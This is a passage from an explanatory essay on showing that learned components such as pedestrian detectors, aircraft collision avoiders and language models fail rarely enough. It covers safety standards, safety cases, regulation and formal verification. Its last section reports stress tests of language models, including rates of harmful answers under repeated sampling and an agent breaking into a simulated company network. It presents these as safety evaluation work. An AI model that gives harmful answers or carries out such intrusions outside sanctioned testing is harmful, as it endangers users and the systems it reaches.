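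Its process for data starts with an analysis of the safety risks and continues through requirements, design, collection, checking and maintenance. For the car that brakes late in low sun, developers could use this process to specify how many images they need with the sun at different angles, and then check whether the dataset contains them. They would also have to ask whether the requirements leave out an important situation. The process makes known gaps easier to find, but a dataset can meet every requirement and still lack a condition that nobody thought to include.

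ISO/PAS 8800 also covers retraining: a retrained component has to be validated and approved again before the developer installs it in vehicles. The document describes properties that developers can use to support a safety claim, but ISO states that it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Developers of camera-based systems, which commonly use these networks, therefore have to work out many of those details themselves.

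ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. Level 3 systems drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, while level 2 systems need a driver's constant supervision. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of the specification that suggests about as much road testing for level 3 systems as for current level 2 systems. They note that deriving the target for higher levels of automation in the same way as for level 2 would make the test infeasible. The suggested amount of driving may be a practical choice, but it would not by itself show that a very low failure rate had been achieved.

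### How much the standard requires

Putze and colleagues find relatively few binding requirements in ISO 21448, and none in its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy that requires a developer to quantify the risk. One company could comply by using a demanding mileage target, while another could use a qualitative argument. This flexibility is partly deliberate, since ISO describes the document as a general argument framework and guidance. As a result, an outsider cannot tell from compliance alone how rare a vehicle's failures are.

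Some of the central definitions in ISO 21448 are circular. The standard defines a hazard by reference to hazardous behaviour but never defines hazardous behaviour, and its diagrams explain the term through concepts that depend on it. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm and defining the other terms in sequence. They also object that, when developers decide which hazards to examine, the standard leaves out exposure and reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions, whereas ISO 26262 grades all three. The standard's justification is that developers at this stage need to know only whether severity or controllability is zero, which Putze and colleagues consider insufficient for such a large change.

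A revision could address these criticisms. ISO lists the first edition, from June 2022, as current but due for revision. According to DIN, the German standards body, work on the second edition began on 14 October 2025, and ISO's committee reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The draft's published scope is the same as the first edition's.

ISO/PAS 8800 is also due for revision. ISO has started work on an 8800 series with separate parts for vocabulary and general requirements. Since June 2026, it has been preparing technical reports on applying the current document and, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, on measuring the safety of learned components.

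## What does UL 4600 ask for in place of a mileage figure?

A developer can comply with ISO 21448 by setting a mileage target or by making a qualitative argument. UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its main requirement is a written argument called a safety case. This must show that the system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The evidence can include test miles, design reviews, simulations and records from the road, but the standard doesn't set a number of test miles.

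### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles between a railway station and a hospital, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 20 mph. The top claim of its safety case is that the shuttles pose no unreasonable risk to anyone on that route in those conditions. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the company divides it into four narrower ones. The table shows invented evidence for each, and a doubt a reviewer might raise.

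| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle drives only in dry weather | It stopped in all 300 trials with artificial rain | The rain sensor may not notice a road that is still wet after a shower |
| It detects people in time to stop | It detected wheelchair users in time in all 3,000 staged encounters | The volunteers used only a few kinds of wheelchair |
| It stops safely if a part fails | Engineers disconnected each sensor and computer in turn, and it always stopped | A dirty camera may keep sending images without reporting a fault |
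| The company will notice and correct problems in service | Staff review recordings every week | The same staff are responsible for keeping the shuttles running |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes doubts that rebut a claim, which are reasons to think it is false, from doubts that undercut it, which are reasons to think the evidence for it is too weak. A recording of a shuttle failing to detect a wheelchair user would rebut the second sub-claim, while the doubt about the few kinds of wheelchair tested only undercuts it. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a failure show with 95% confidence that the shuttle detects wheelchair users late at most once in 1,000 encounters, but only for wheelchairs like those in the test. The company can test more kinds or narrow its claim.

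A reviewer should also ask whether the sub-claims are enough to establish the top claim. These four are not, because a shuttle could satisfy all of them and still brake so hard that a standing passenger falls and breaks a hip. The company needs a fifth sub-claim about braking, and a reviewer would not have found that gap by asking for more evidence for the first four.

### Topics, prompts and assessors

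UL 4600 reduces the chance of such omissions by listing what a safety case must cover. UL describes the approach as claim-based, with prescribed topics but no prescribed argument. The topics include risk assessment, interaction with people, autonomy functions, software engineering, testing and maintenance. Under each topic, the standard lists "prompt elements", which are points the developer must consider. If a point does not apply to the product, the developer must explain why.

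The lists are deliberately incomplete, so a developer could address every prompt and still have an unsafe vehicle. According to the standard's scope, quoted by GlobalSpec, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams should add their own items.

For a learned component, the case has to cover the training data, the testing, how the component responds to small variations in its input, and the effect of later changes such as retraining. The shuttle company would have to explain how it chose which kinds of wheelchair to photograph and why that selection represents the people around the hospital. UL 4600 sets no required accuracy, which suits a component that has no complete specification but leaves the assessor to judge whether the company's explanation is good enough.

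The developer also has to accept that its list of hazards is incomplete and show how it will find and handle the missing ones after release. It could support this part of the case with a Good–Turing estimate of how often new kinds of surprise will still occur.

Someone outside the development team then has to check the case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, on Koopman's website, describes this independent assessment as mainly an audit of whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the team assess the technical substance. The developer does not have to publish the case, and the assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard without revealing its contents. An outsider who learns that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 therefore doesn't know whether its developer claims a failure rate, or what that rate is.

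The second edition, of March 2022, gave the independent assessor a more substantive role. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), it also revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking, and added a requirement that occupants or authorised operators be able to get out safely on demand. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023 and the latest in GlobalSpec's document history, added self-driving trucks.

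### One indicator, from claim to alarm

A safety case describes what the developer believed at release. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to check whether those beliefs still hold. Each indicator links a measured quantity and a threshold to a claim in the case. A measurement beyond the threshold is a sign that the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

The shuttle company claims that its shuttles detect wheelchair users late in at most one of every 1,000 encounters. It defines "late" as closer than 20 metres, about twice the distance the shuttle needs to stop from 20 mph. If a shuttle first detects someone at, for example, 12 metres, software can search the earlier images to confirm that the person was already visible at 20. This method can't find people the shuttle never detected, so staff also watch a random sample of the recordings.

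The fleet meets about 2,000 wheelchair users a month, so at the claimed limit the company would expect two late detections. It sets the alarm at six. Under a Poisson distribution, a fleet exactly at the limit would reach six in 1.7% of months, or about once in five years. The chance of an alarm in the first month would be 81% if the rate rose to four per 1,000, but 21% if it only doubled to two per 1,000. A lower threshold would catch small changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

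One month, the company counts nine late detections. Seven of the nine people were using wheelchairs with a sun canopy, which none of the test wheelchairs had. The company immediately limits the shuttles to 12 mph, so that they can stop in less than 5 metres, and withdraws its claim for wheelchairs with canopies. It then collects new images, retrains the detector and repeats the 3,000 staged encounters with canopies included. Because the reviewer was right to doubt the few kinds of wheelchair, the company also adds a second indicator, which counts the kinds of wheelchair that appear in the recordings but not in the training data. The speed limit stays in place until the new evidence supports the revised claim.

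The hard part is choosing indicators closely related to harm. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as near misses. It reports a test of leading indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US collection of recorded human driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, meaning that a random crash ranked as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

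An indicator with that score might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, it would flag 25,000 normal stretches for every crash it caught. A single flag would therefore be very weak evidence of a crash, though the indicator could still help detect that a fleet has begun to follow other cars more closely. The recordings are also of human drivers, so the result doesn't show how well the indicator works for an automated vehicle with different weaknesses.

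### Waymo's case

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking whether deployed vehicles meet the metrics on which their approval was based. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's current approach as layered, dynamic and credible. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria for separate layers covering the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and operation in service. Before release, Waymo predicts how safe the vehicle will be and must find that prediction acceptable. Experience on the road should then increase confidence in the prediction. Waymo uses a separate procedure, the Case Credibility Assessment, to examine whether the safety argument and its evidence are trustworthy.

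In June 2025, Waymo published the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its system is ready for the road, and described who makes the decision. It says no other company had published so much detail about its safety processes. Outsiders can now examine the criteria, but they would need the evidence for a particular release to judge whether it met them. If Waymo applied the criteria to the software of 20 August 2025, doing so did not reveal the fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

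An outside audit followed in November 2025, the same month Waymo was installing the school-bus repair. Waymo's announcement, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* (2025), says that the German testing company TÜV SÜD spent several months reviewing its safety case programme and its remote assistance, in which staff give the cars information in confusing situations. EVMagz reports that TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo develops and maintains the case, including its policies, management and working practices. Waymo says the audit was meant to verify that its methods and processes are robust. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows a serious procedure, but it is not an independent finding that the cars' failure rate is low.

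### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that the shuttle is safe will naturally collect tests that it passes, and is less likely to think of an unusual wheelchair than an engineer who has to work out how the shuttle could kill someone. Leveson prefers to start from possible accidents and work back to their causes. She also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

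The best-known bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, failed to check the work properly. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

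Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to such problems with a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They treat the argument as an approximation to a deductive proof, in which the top claim must be true if all the sub-claims are. The shuttle company's four sub-claims would fail this test because of the passenger who falls. Whoever writes the case must also record the doubts they considered and how they dealt with each one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this as adding a negative perspective to the positive one, and then a residual perspective for the doubts that remain, which someone must accept before the case is complete.

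This partly answers Leveson's objection, because it makes the search for flaws part of the work. But a team that wants to release its product can still list weak doubts and overlook strong ones. One proposed measure of confidence counts how many of the listed doubts the team has resolved. The shuttle company could score nine out of ten by resolving nine minor doubts and leaving the one about wheelchairs unresolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add.

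Assigning probabilities to the claims does not solve the problem either. If the company is 95% confident in each of its four sub-claims, and they are independent, it can be only 81% confident that all four are true. A real case may have 100 sub-claims, and 99% confidence in each would then give 37% for the whole. The result could be much higher if the sub-claims tend to be true or false together, but the company would have to know how closely they are related. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Graydon and Holloway reached rather negative conclusions about such calculations. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to avoid those criticisms, but they warn that its absolute figures for high-level claims mean little. They recommend using the figures only to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help. So 95% confidence in a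 safety case does not mean the same as a 95% confidence level in a road test.

Independent assessors can bring a different motive, provided they have the time and expertise to challenge the developer. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent assessor is not enough.

### Who checks the case under the new rules?

Regulators have adopted the safety case or similar evidence quickly, but they differ on who has to review it.

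| Rules | Main evidence | Who reviews it | Numerical failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case, audited safety management, tests and monitoring | A public approval authority | None |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Manufacturer's documentation, safety management and tests | A public approval authority | An indicative figure only |
| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Technical approval and evidence of safe, legal driving | The approval authority and the transport secretary | None |
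| US federal law | No specific rule for automated driving; a bill would require a safety case | The manufacturer, under the draft bill | None |

The UN forum's June 2026 decision produced a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as EU members and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and others can adopt through their own laws. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after release and report significant safety events. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the regulation would take effect about a month after adoption, but the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for the binding regulation, because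 countries have six months to object to a new one.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of the global version contained general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative ones. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) shows that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers also partly decide what a "competent and careful" driver means. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies that standard.

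In September 2026, British officials identified requirements in the regulation that have no specific provisions for assessing them. Japan has asked how to regulate end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. The safety case for such a system is hard to divide into sub-claims like the shuttle company's, because the system may have no separate pedestrian detector to test. The Netherlands has proposed regulating how manufacturers manage AI, partly to avoid reapproving every model update. This would make updates much easier, but regulators would depend on the manufacturer's own process to catch a release like Waymo's in August 2025.

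The European Union's existing rules, from 2022, require documentation showing that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. They also give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. At an average speed of 25 mph, that is a little over a third of the death rate for human drivers in the US in 2013. Confirming it at 95% confidence through test driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars. A manufacturer that adopts the limit therefore still needs other evidence, before release, that its system meets it.

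Britain considered a numerical target but rejected it. The government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The government also doubts that local collision records are reliable enough for a fair benchmark. The draft instead sets out ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. The government argues that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers.

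That argument is weaker for rare failures than for ordinary driving. An examiner can watch a vehicle anticipate hazards well for a whole day without meeting the one kind of wheelchair it can't detect. The principles still offer some protection. Vehicles must not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, and any comparison with human drivers must use unimpaired, law-abiding drivers in comparable places. The transport secretary must also report on the fleet's performance every year. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was to close on 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

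In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the law requires federal safety standards to be specific and objective. A safety case fits poorly into that system. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would require one for every automated driving system and give regulators access to it, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February, according to CongressDocket (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that an earlier draft let manufacturers certify their own safety cases and stopped states from regulating vehicles with a case on file. Self-certification would remove the independent check that is supposed to counter confirmation bias. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments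 until 31 July 2027.

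## How are learned components approved in aircraft and other critical systems?

Regulators in other industries have approved safety-critical software for decades. Some rely on counting failures, which is impractical for road deaths but works for their systems because those act rarely and testers can trigger them as often as they like. Aviation authorities mostly don't count software failures, and learned components fit poorly into the method they use instead.

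### Systems that act only on demand

A nuclear reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down on the rare occasions when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range, so engineers measure its reliability in failures per demand. A flight control system works continuously, so they measure its reliability in failures per hour. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets separate limits for each kind of use. The table shows the limits for the standard's strictest level and the failure-free tests that *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives for them.

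| | Acts on demand | Works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure rate allowed | 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 100 million hours |
| Test without failure, 95% confidence | 30,000 demands | 300 million hours |
| Test without failure, 99% confidence | 46,000 demands | 460 million hours |
| Time for one copy to finish the 95% test | 3 weeks, at one demand a minute | 34,000 years |

The two limits describe almost the same danger. If a plant needs its protection system once a year, one failure in 10,000 demands is one failure in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 in 100 million hours. The test on the left is short because the testers supply the demands themselves instead of waiting for them, so they can cover 30,000 years' worth of demands in three weeks. Nobody can speed up continuous operation this way. The aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours is ten times stricter still.

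The shortcut works only if each demand is independent of the earlier ones. Ladkin gives the example of some nuclear protection systems, which start from a fixed state, react to a short series of readings, and return to the same state before the next demand. The test demands must also occur in the same proportions as real ones, and the testers must notice every failure. Hidden influences can also invalidate the result. In one assessment Ladkin describes, the developer was certain that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

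Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think these conditions rarely hold. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, so it would pass the 46,000-run test but be certain to fail later. Resetting the program after every run would clear a counter held in memory, so this example mostly shows why Ladkin insists on a reset. Their stronger example is a program that mishandles 29 February. It could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours without a failure before the next leap day. A reset would not help, and testers would find the fault only if they included that date.

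The arithmetic doesn't depend on people having written the program as rules, so a learned component that starts afresh on each demand could pass the same test. The difficulty would be drawing realistic demands. For a reactor, these are short sequences of a few readings, but for a pedestrian detector they are all the street scenes the vehicle may encounter.

### A case where ordinary statistics suffice

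Some learned components make errors often enough that a clinical trial can measure their error rate. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The trial that supported the decision had usable results for 819 patients. The program detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it (87%) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not (90%).

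With 198 diseased patients, the margin of error on the 87% is about five percentage points, which is precise enough to decide about screening. A regulator can accept one miss in eight because a miss usually delays treatment rather than killing the patient, who should be screened again a year later. If the limit had been one miss in 10,000, a failure-free test would have needed 30,000 patients with the disease, which means recruiting about 124,000 people at the trial's rate of disease.

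The trial measured an average, which can hide failures in rare cases, as with the pedestrian classifiers described earlier. A form of the disease that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably not have appeared in the trial.

### Why aviation doesn't count software failures

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, grades software by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Levels with more severe consequences require more checking during development, an approach called development assurance. Daniels and Tudor report that DO-178C explicitly warns against inferring a failure rate from a level. An aircraft maker therefore calculates failure probabilities for the hardware but does not have to count failures to show that its software fails less than once in a billion hours.

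Much of this checking depends on traceability, which means that engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can then find requirements that have no code, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody wanted. For the higher levels, engineers must also show that their tests exercised every part of the code.

Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by arguing that software does not corrode or wear out, so hardware statistics do not apply to it. Ladkin and Littlewood, whom they quote, answer that nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail, and that probability is the right way to describe this uncertainty. Ladkin and Littlewood seem right in principle, but Daniels and Tudor's examples show how hard it can be to meet the conditions in practice. As Littlewood and Strigini complained,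 though, nobody was collecting good evidence on how well development assurance practices work.

According to Daniels and Tudor, officials from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a meeting that they would not accept development assurance as the only protection against an error that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls at once. The FAA disagreed, and in 2022 the two agencies were trying to agree on a common position.

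People design conventional software so that others can audit it, but training produces the detailed design of a learned component, and nobody can trace that design directly to the system's requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describe this problem in their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Even a small network may have 13,000 weights, and no engineer can say which requirement any one of them serves. Measuring test coverage helps little, because almost every input exercises every neuron to some degree.

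### The position in late 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard or binding rules written specifically for learned components. The table shows the main documents.

| Document | What it covers | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Models trained on labelled examples and fixed before use, up to level C | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
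| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March, responses pending |
| EASA's second proposal | Adapting the general rules to particular areas of aviation | Still to come |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation to the guidance | Comments closed on 12 August |

The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now gives the December date for the standard and mid-2027 for a report on reinforcement learning.

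Level C covers failures whose effects are major but not hazardous or catastrophic. The presentation explains the Level C limit as a precaution because the technology is new. The limit also keeps learned components roughly within the range of failure rates that can be checked by counting failures. FAA guidance allows a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could complete the 300,000-hour failure-free test in one year.

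The presentation is inconsistent about whether the number of errors matters. It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A detector that misses one aircraft in 1,000 is incorrect under the first view but may be acceptable under the second. Standards writers will have to decide how many errors are acceptable, which they did not have to do for DO-178C.

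EASA's rules are further from completion. EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by the human's role. Level 1 AI assists people, level 2 AI can act automatically under their oversight, and level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the first proposal covers only systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA describes level 3 only in its latest concept paper, which is guidance, not law (EASA, 2026).

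Under this guidance, developers need evidence that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, including evidence about how they chose and labelled their data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework*, a 2025 preprint, finds that developers get little help in defining that domain and proposes a method for doing so.

The first products have modest roles. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected alerts for runway overruns to come first and traffic detection to follow. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that a traffic detector called PilotEye was going through certification with both the FAA and EASA. PilotEye supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems by scanning for birds, gliders and parachutes and alerting the pilots. The pilots may still see a glider that PilotEye misses, so its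 makers do not need to prove an extremely low failure rate.

### Proving what a small network will do

Engineers can sometimes prove how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs, which testing cannot do. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

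Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit is on when it passes on a positive number unchanged and off when it turns a negative one into zero. If each unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input in a given range produces forbidden advice. But 300 units have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 10^90, too many to check one by one. Reluplex leaves units undecided and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. It ends with either a proof that no input in the range breaks the rule or an input that does.

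Under one rule, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both moving at more than 950 feet per second. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks tested against this rule obey it, which took about eight hours in total. Proving a different rule for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. It found violations of some rules.

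These proofs are certain but narrow. The head-on rule covers only about one part in 40 million of the inputs the networks accept. Two aircraft as close as the rule describes would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn to help, so the proof rules out an absurd answer but does not show that the system prevents collisions. It also assumes the five inputs are correct, so a sensor that reports the wrong distance can still cause a crash.

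Solvers have improved a lot since then. In the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, the best tools now prove or disprove each ACAS Xu rule within a time limit of about two minutes. By 2024 they could also handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, though for these they typically prove only that very small changes to the pixels of one particular image will not change the classification. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed in the worst cases probably grows exponentially with network size.

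A solver can check how a network behaves when another aircraft is straight ahead, because that situation can be defined by ranges of five input numbers. Nobody can define such ranges for images of wheelchair users, so perception lacks a specification to check against, and faster computers would not supply one.

### A simple controller that takes over

Even conventional software takes a lot of work to prove correct. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the verified core of an operating system, whose 10,000 lines of code required about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. One response is to verify only a small part of the system and let that part override the rest.

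The Simplex architecture uses two controllers. A complex controller, which may be learned, normally runs the machine, and a simple, carefully verified one serves as a backup. Engineers define a set of safe states and, within that set, a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. When the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region, the simple controller takes over. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose backup uses the control laws of the older 747.

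If a drone flies towards a fence at 10 metres per second, needs half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking. To keep the drone from crossing, the switch that overrides its learned controller must act at least 15 metres from the fence. As long as it does, no mistake by the controller can send the drone across. The safety argument depends on the brakes, the switch and the measurements of speed and distance, all of which engineers can check by conventional methods.

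Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much confidence such a pair deserves. To avoid the problem of two channels failing on the same hard inputs, they estimate the probability that the backup contains any fault at all, which does not depend on the input. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, gives the assessor's probability that the system fails on a demand as

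P(failure) = C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, P_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, and C is the probability that a shared cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes both fail. If P_A and P_B are each one in 1,000 and C is one in 100,000, the result is 1.1 in 100,000. About 3,000 failure-free demands would support that value of P_A, so the test is easy to complete.

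Over 90% of the result comes from C, which no one has measured. The chapter takes C from a limit on the reliability that the British nuclear industry may claim. It quotes that limit per operating hour, although the calculation is per demand. P_B is also a judgement. If the assessor could justify only 90% confidence that the backup is perfect, the system's failure probability would be ten times higher, about 1.1 in 10,000.

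The formula also assumes that the switch always detects when the complex channel is failing. If it missed one failure in ten, those misses alone would add about one failure in 10,000 demands. The machine also needs a safe state to go to. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Stopping isn't always safe for a car either, as when a Waymo halted on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

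In cars, the switch is the weak point because it has to recognise danger in a street scene. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot be verifiable, detect real dangers and ignore harmless objects at the same time. In their example, a monitor using a laser scanner brakes when 10% of the beams hit something nearby. It could miss a motorcycle, which may block fewer beams than that, but a threshold low enough to catch the motorcycle would make it brake for falling snow. Software that can tell the two apart may be too complex to verify.

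Their alternative, certified control, leaves the hard part to the unverified main system, which must select laser readings showing that the path ahead is clear. The sensor signs each reading so that the system cannot invent one. The monitor only checks that the readings are genuine and close enough together to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. In snow, the main system can choose beams that passed between the flakes. Jackson and colleagues built this for a small race car and formally verified the checker. Certifying that a path is safe is harder than certifying that it is clear, because the readings cannot show that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

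## Does the sample-size argument apply to general-purpose AI?

The learned components described so far each do one job, such as detecting pedestrians or avoiding other aircraft. A general-purpose language model answers whatever people type, and agents built on such models carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The arithmetic of rare failures is the same for them. Suppose a developer draws a million test prompts at random from those that users will send, and none produces a harmful answer. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 harmful answers per million prompts at 95% confidence, which still allows 3,000 in a billion prompts.

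*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of prompts every day. To show that a billion daily prompts produce at most one harmful answer a day, a developer would need to test 3 billion prompts without getting a single harmful answer.

The test also needs a grader, and since nobody can read a million answers, the grader is usually another AI model. If it catches only a share s of the harmful answers, the upper limit after n clean prompts rises to

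3 / (s × n)

A grader that misses half of the failures doubles the limit to 6 per million. The result also depends on the definition of harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish.

### What is easier than on the road

Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. A developer, by contrast, can send prompts to thousands of copies of a model at once, and a harmful answer in a test hurts nobody. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested three very small models on eight kinds of input, running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model. A new release is also less of a setback than for a car, because the developer can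 rerun the whole test.

Testers can even repeat a situation exactly. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five freely available models. For each request, they compared a single answer, made of the words the model rated most probable, with 10,000 answers generated partly at random.

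| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe. The larger test shows that they differ in safety and that all five models are less safe than the single answers suggest.

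Testing agents is much more expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra break into a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs without a failure would cost about $500,000 and show only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would cost about $500 million. Most agent tasks are shorter, but the tasks on which an agent could do the most damage may well be long.

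### What is harder

Miles are a natural unit of exposure for cars, but AI has no agreed unit. A developer could count prompts, conversations, agent runs or hours of work, and the choice affects how rare failures appear. If a model fails once per million prompts, an agent that prompts it 1,000 times in each run would fail about once in 1,000 runs.

A general-purpose model also has no operational design domain like a robotaxi's. Waymo could take its cars off freeways when they failed there. People use a chatbot for medical questions, homework and computer code, and they find new uses as models improve, so a representative sample of prompts can soon be out of date. Many of these tasks also lack a human benchmark like the one police crash records provide for driving. For example, nobody records how often human experts give strangers dangerous advice.

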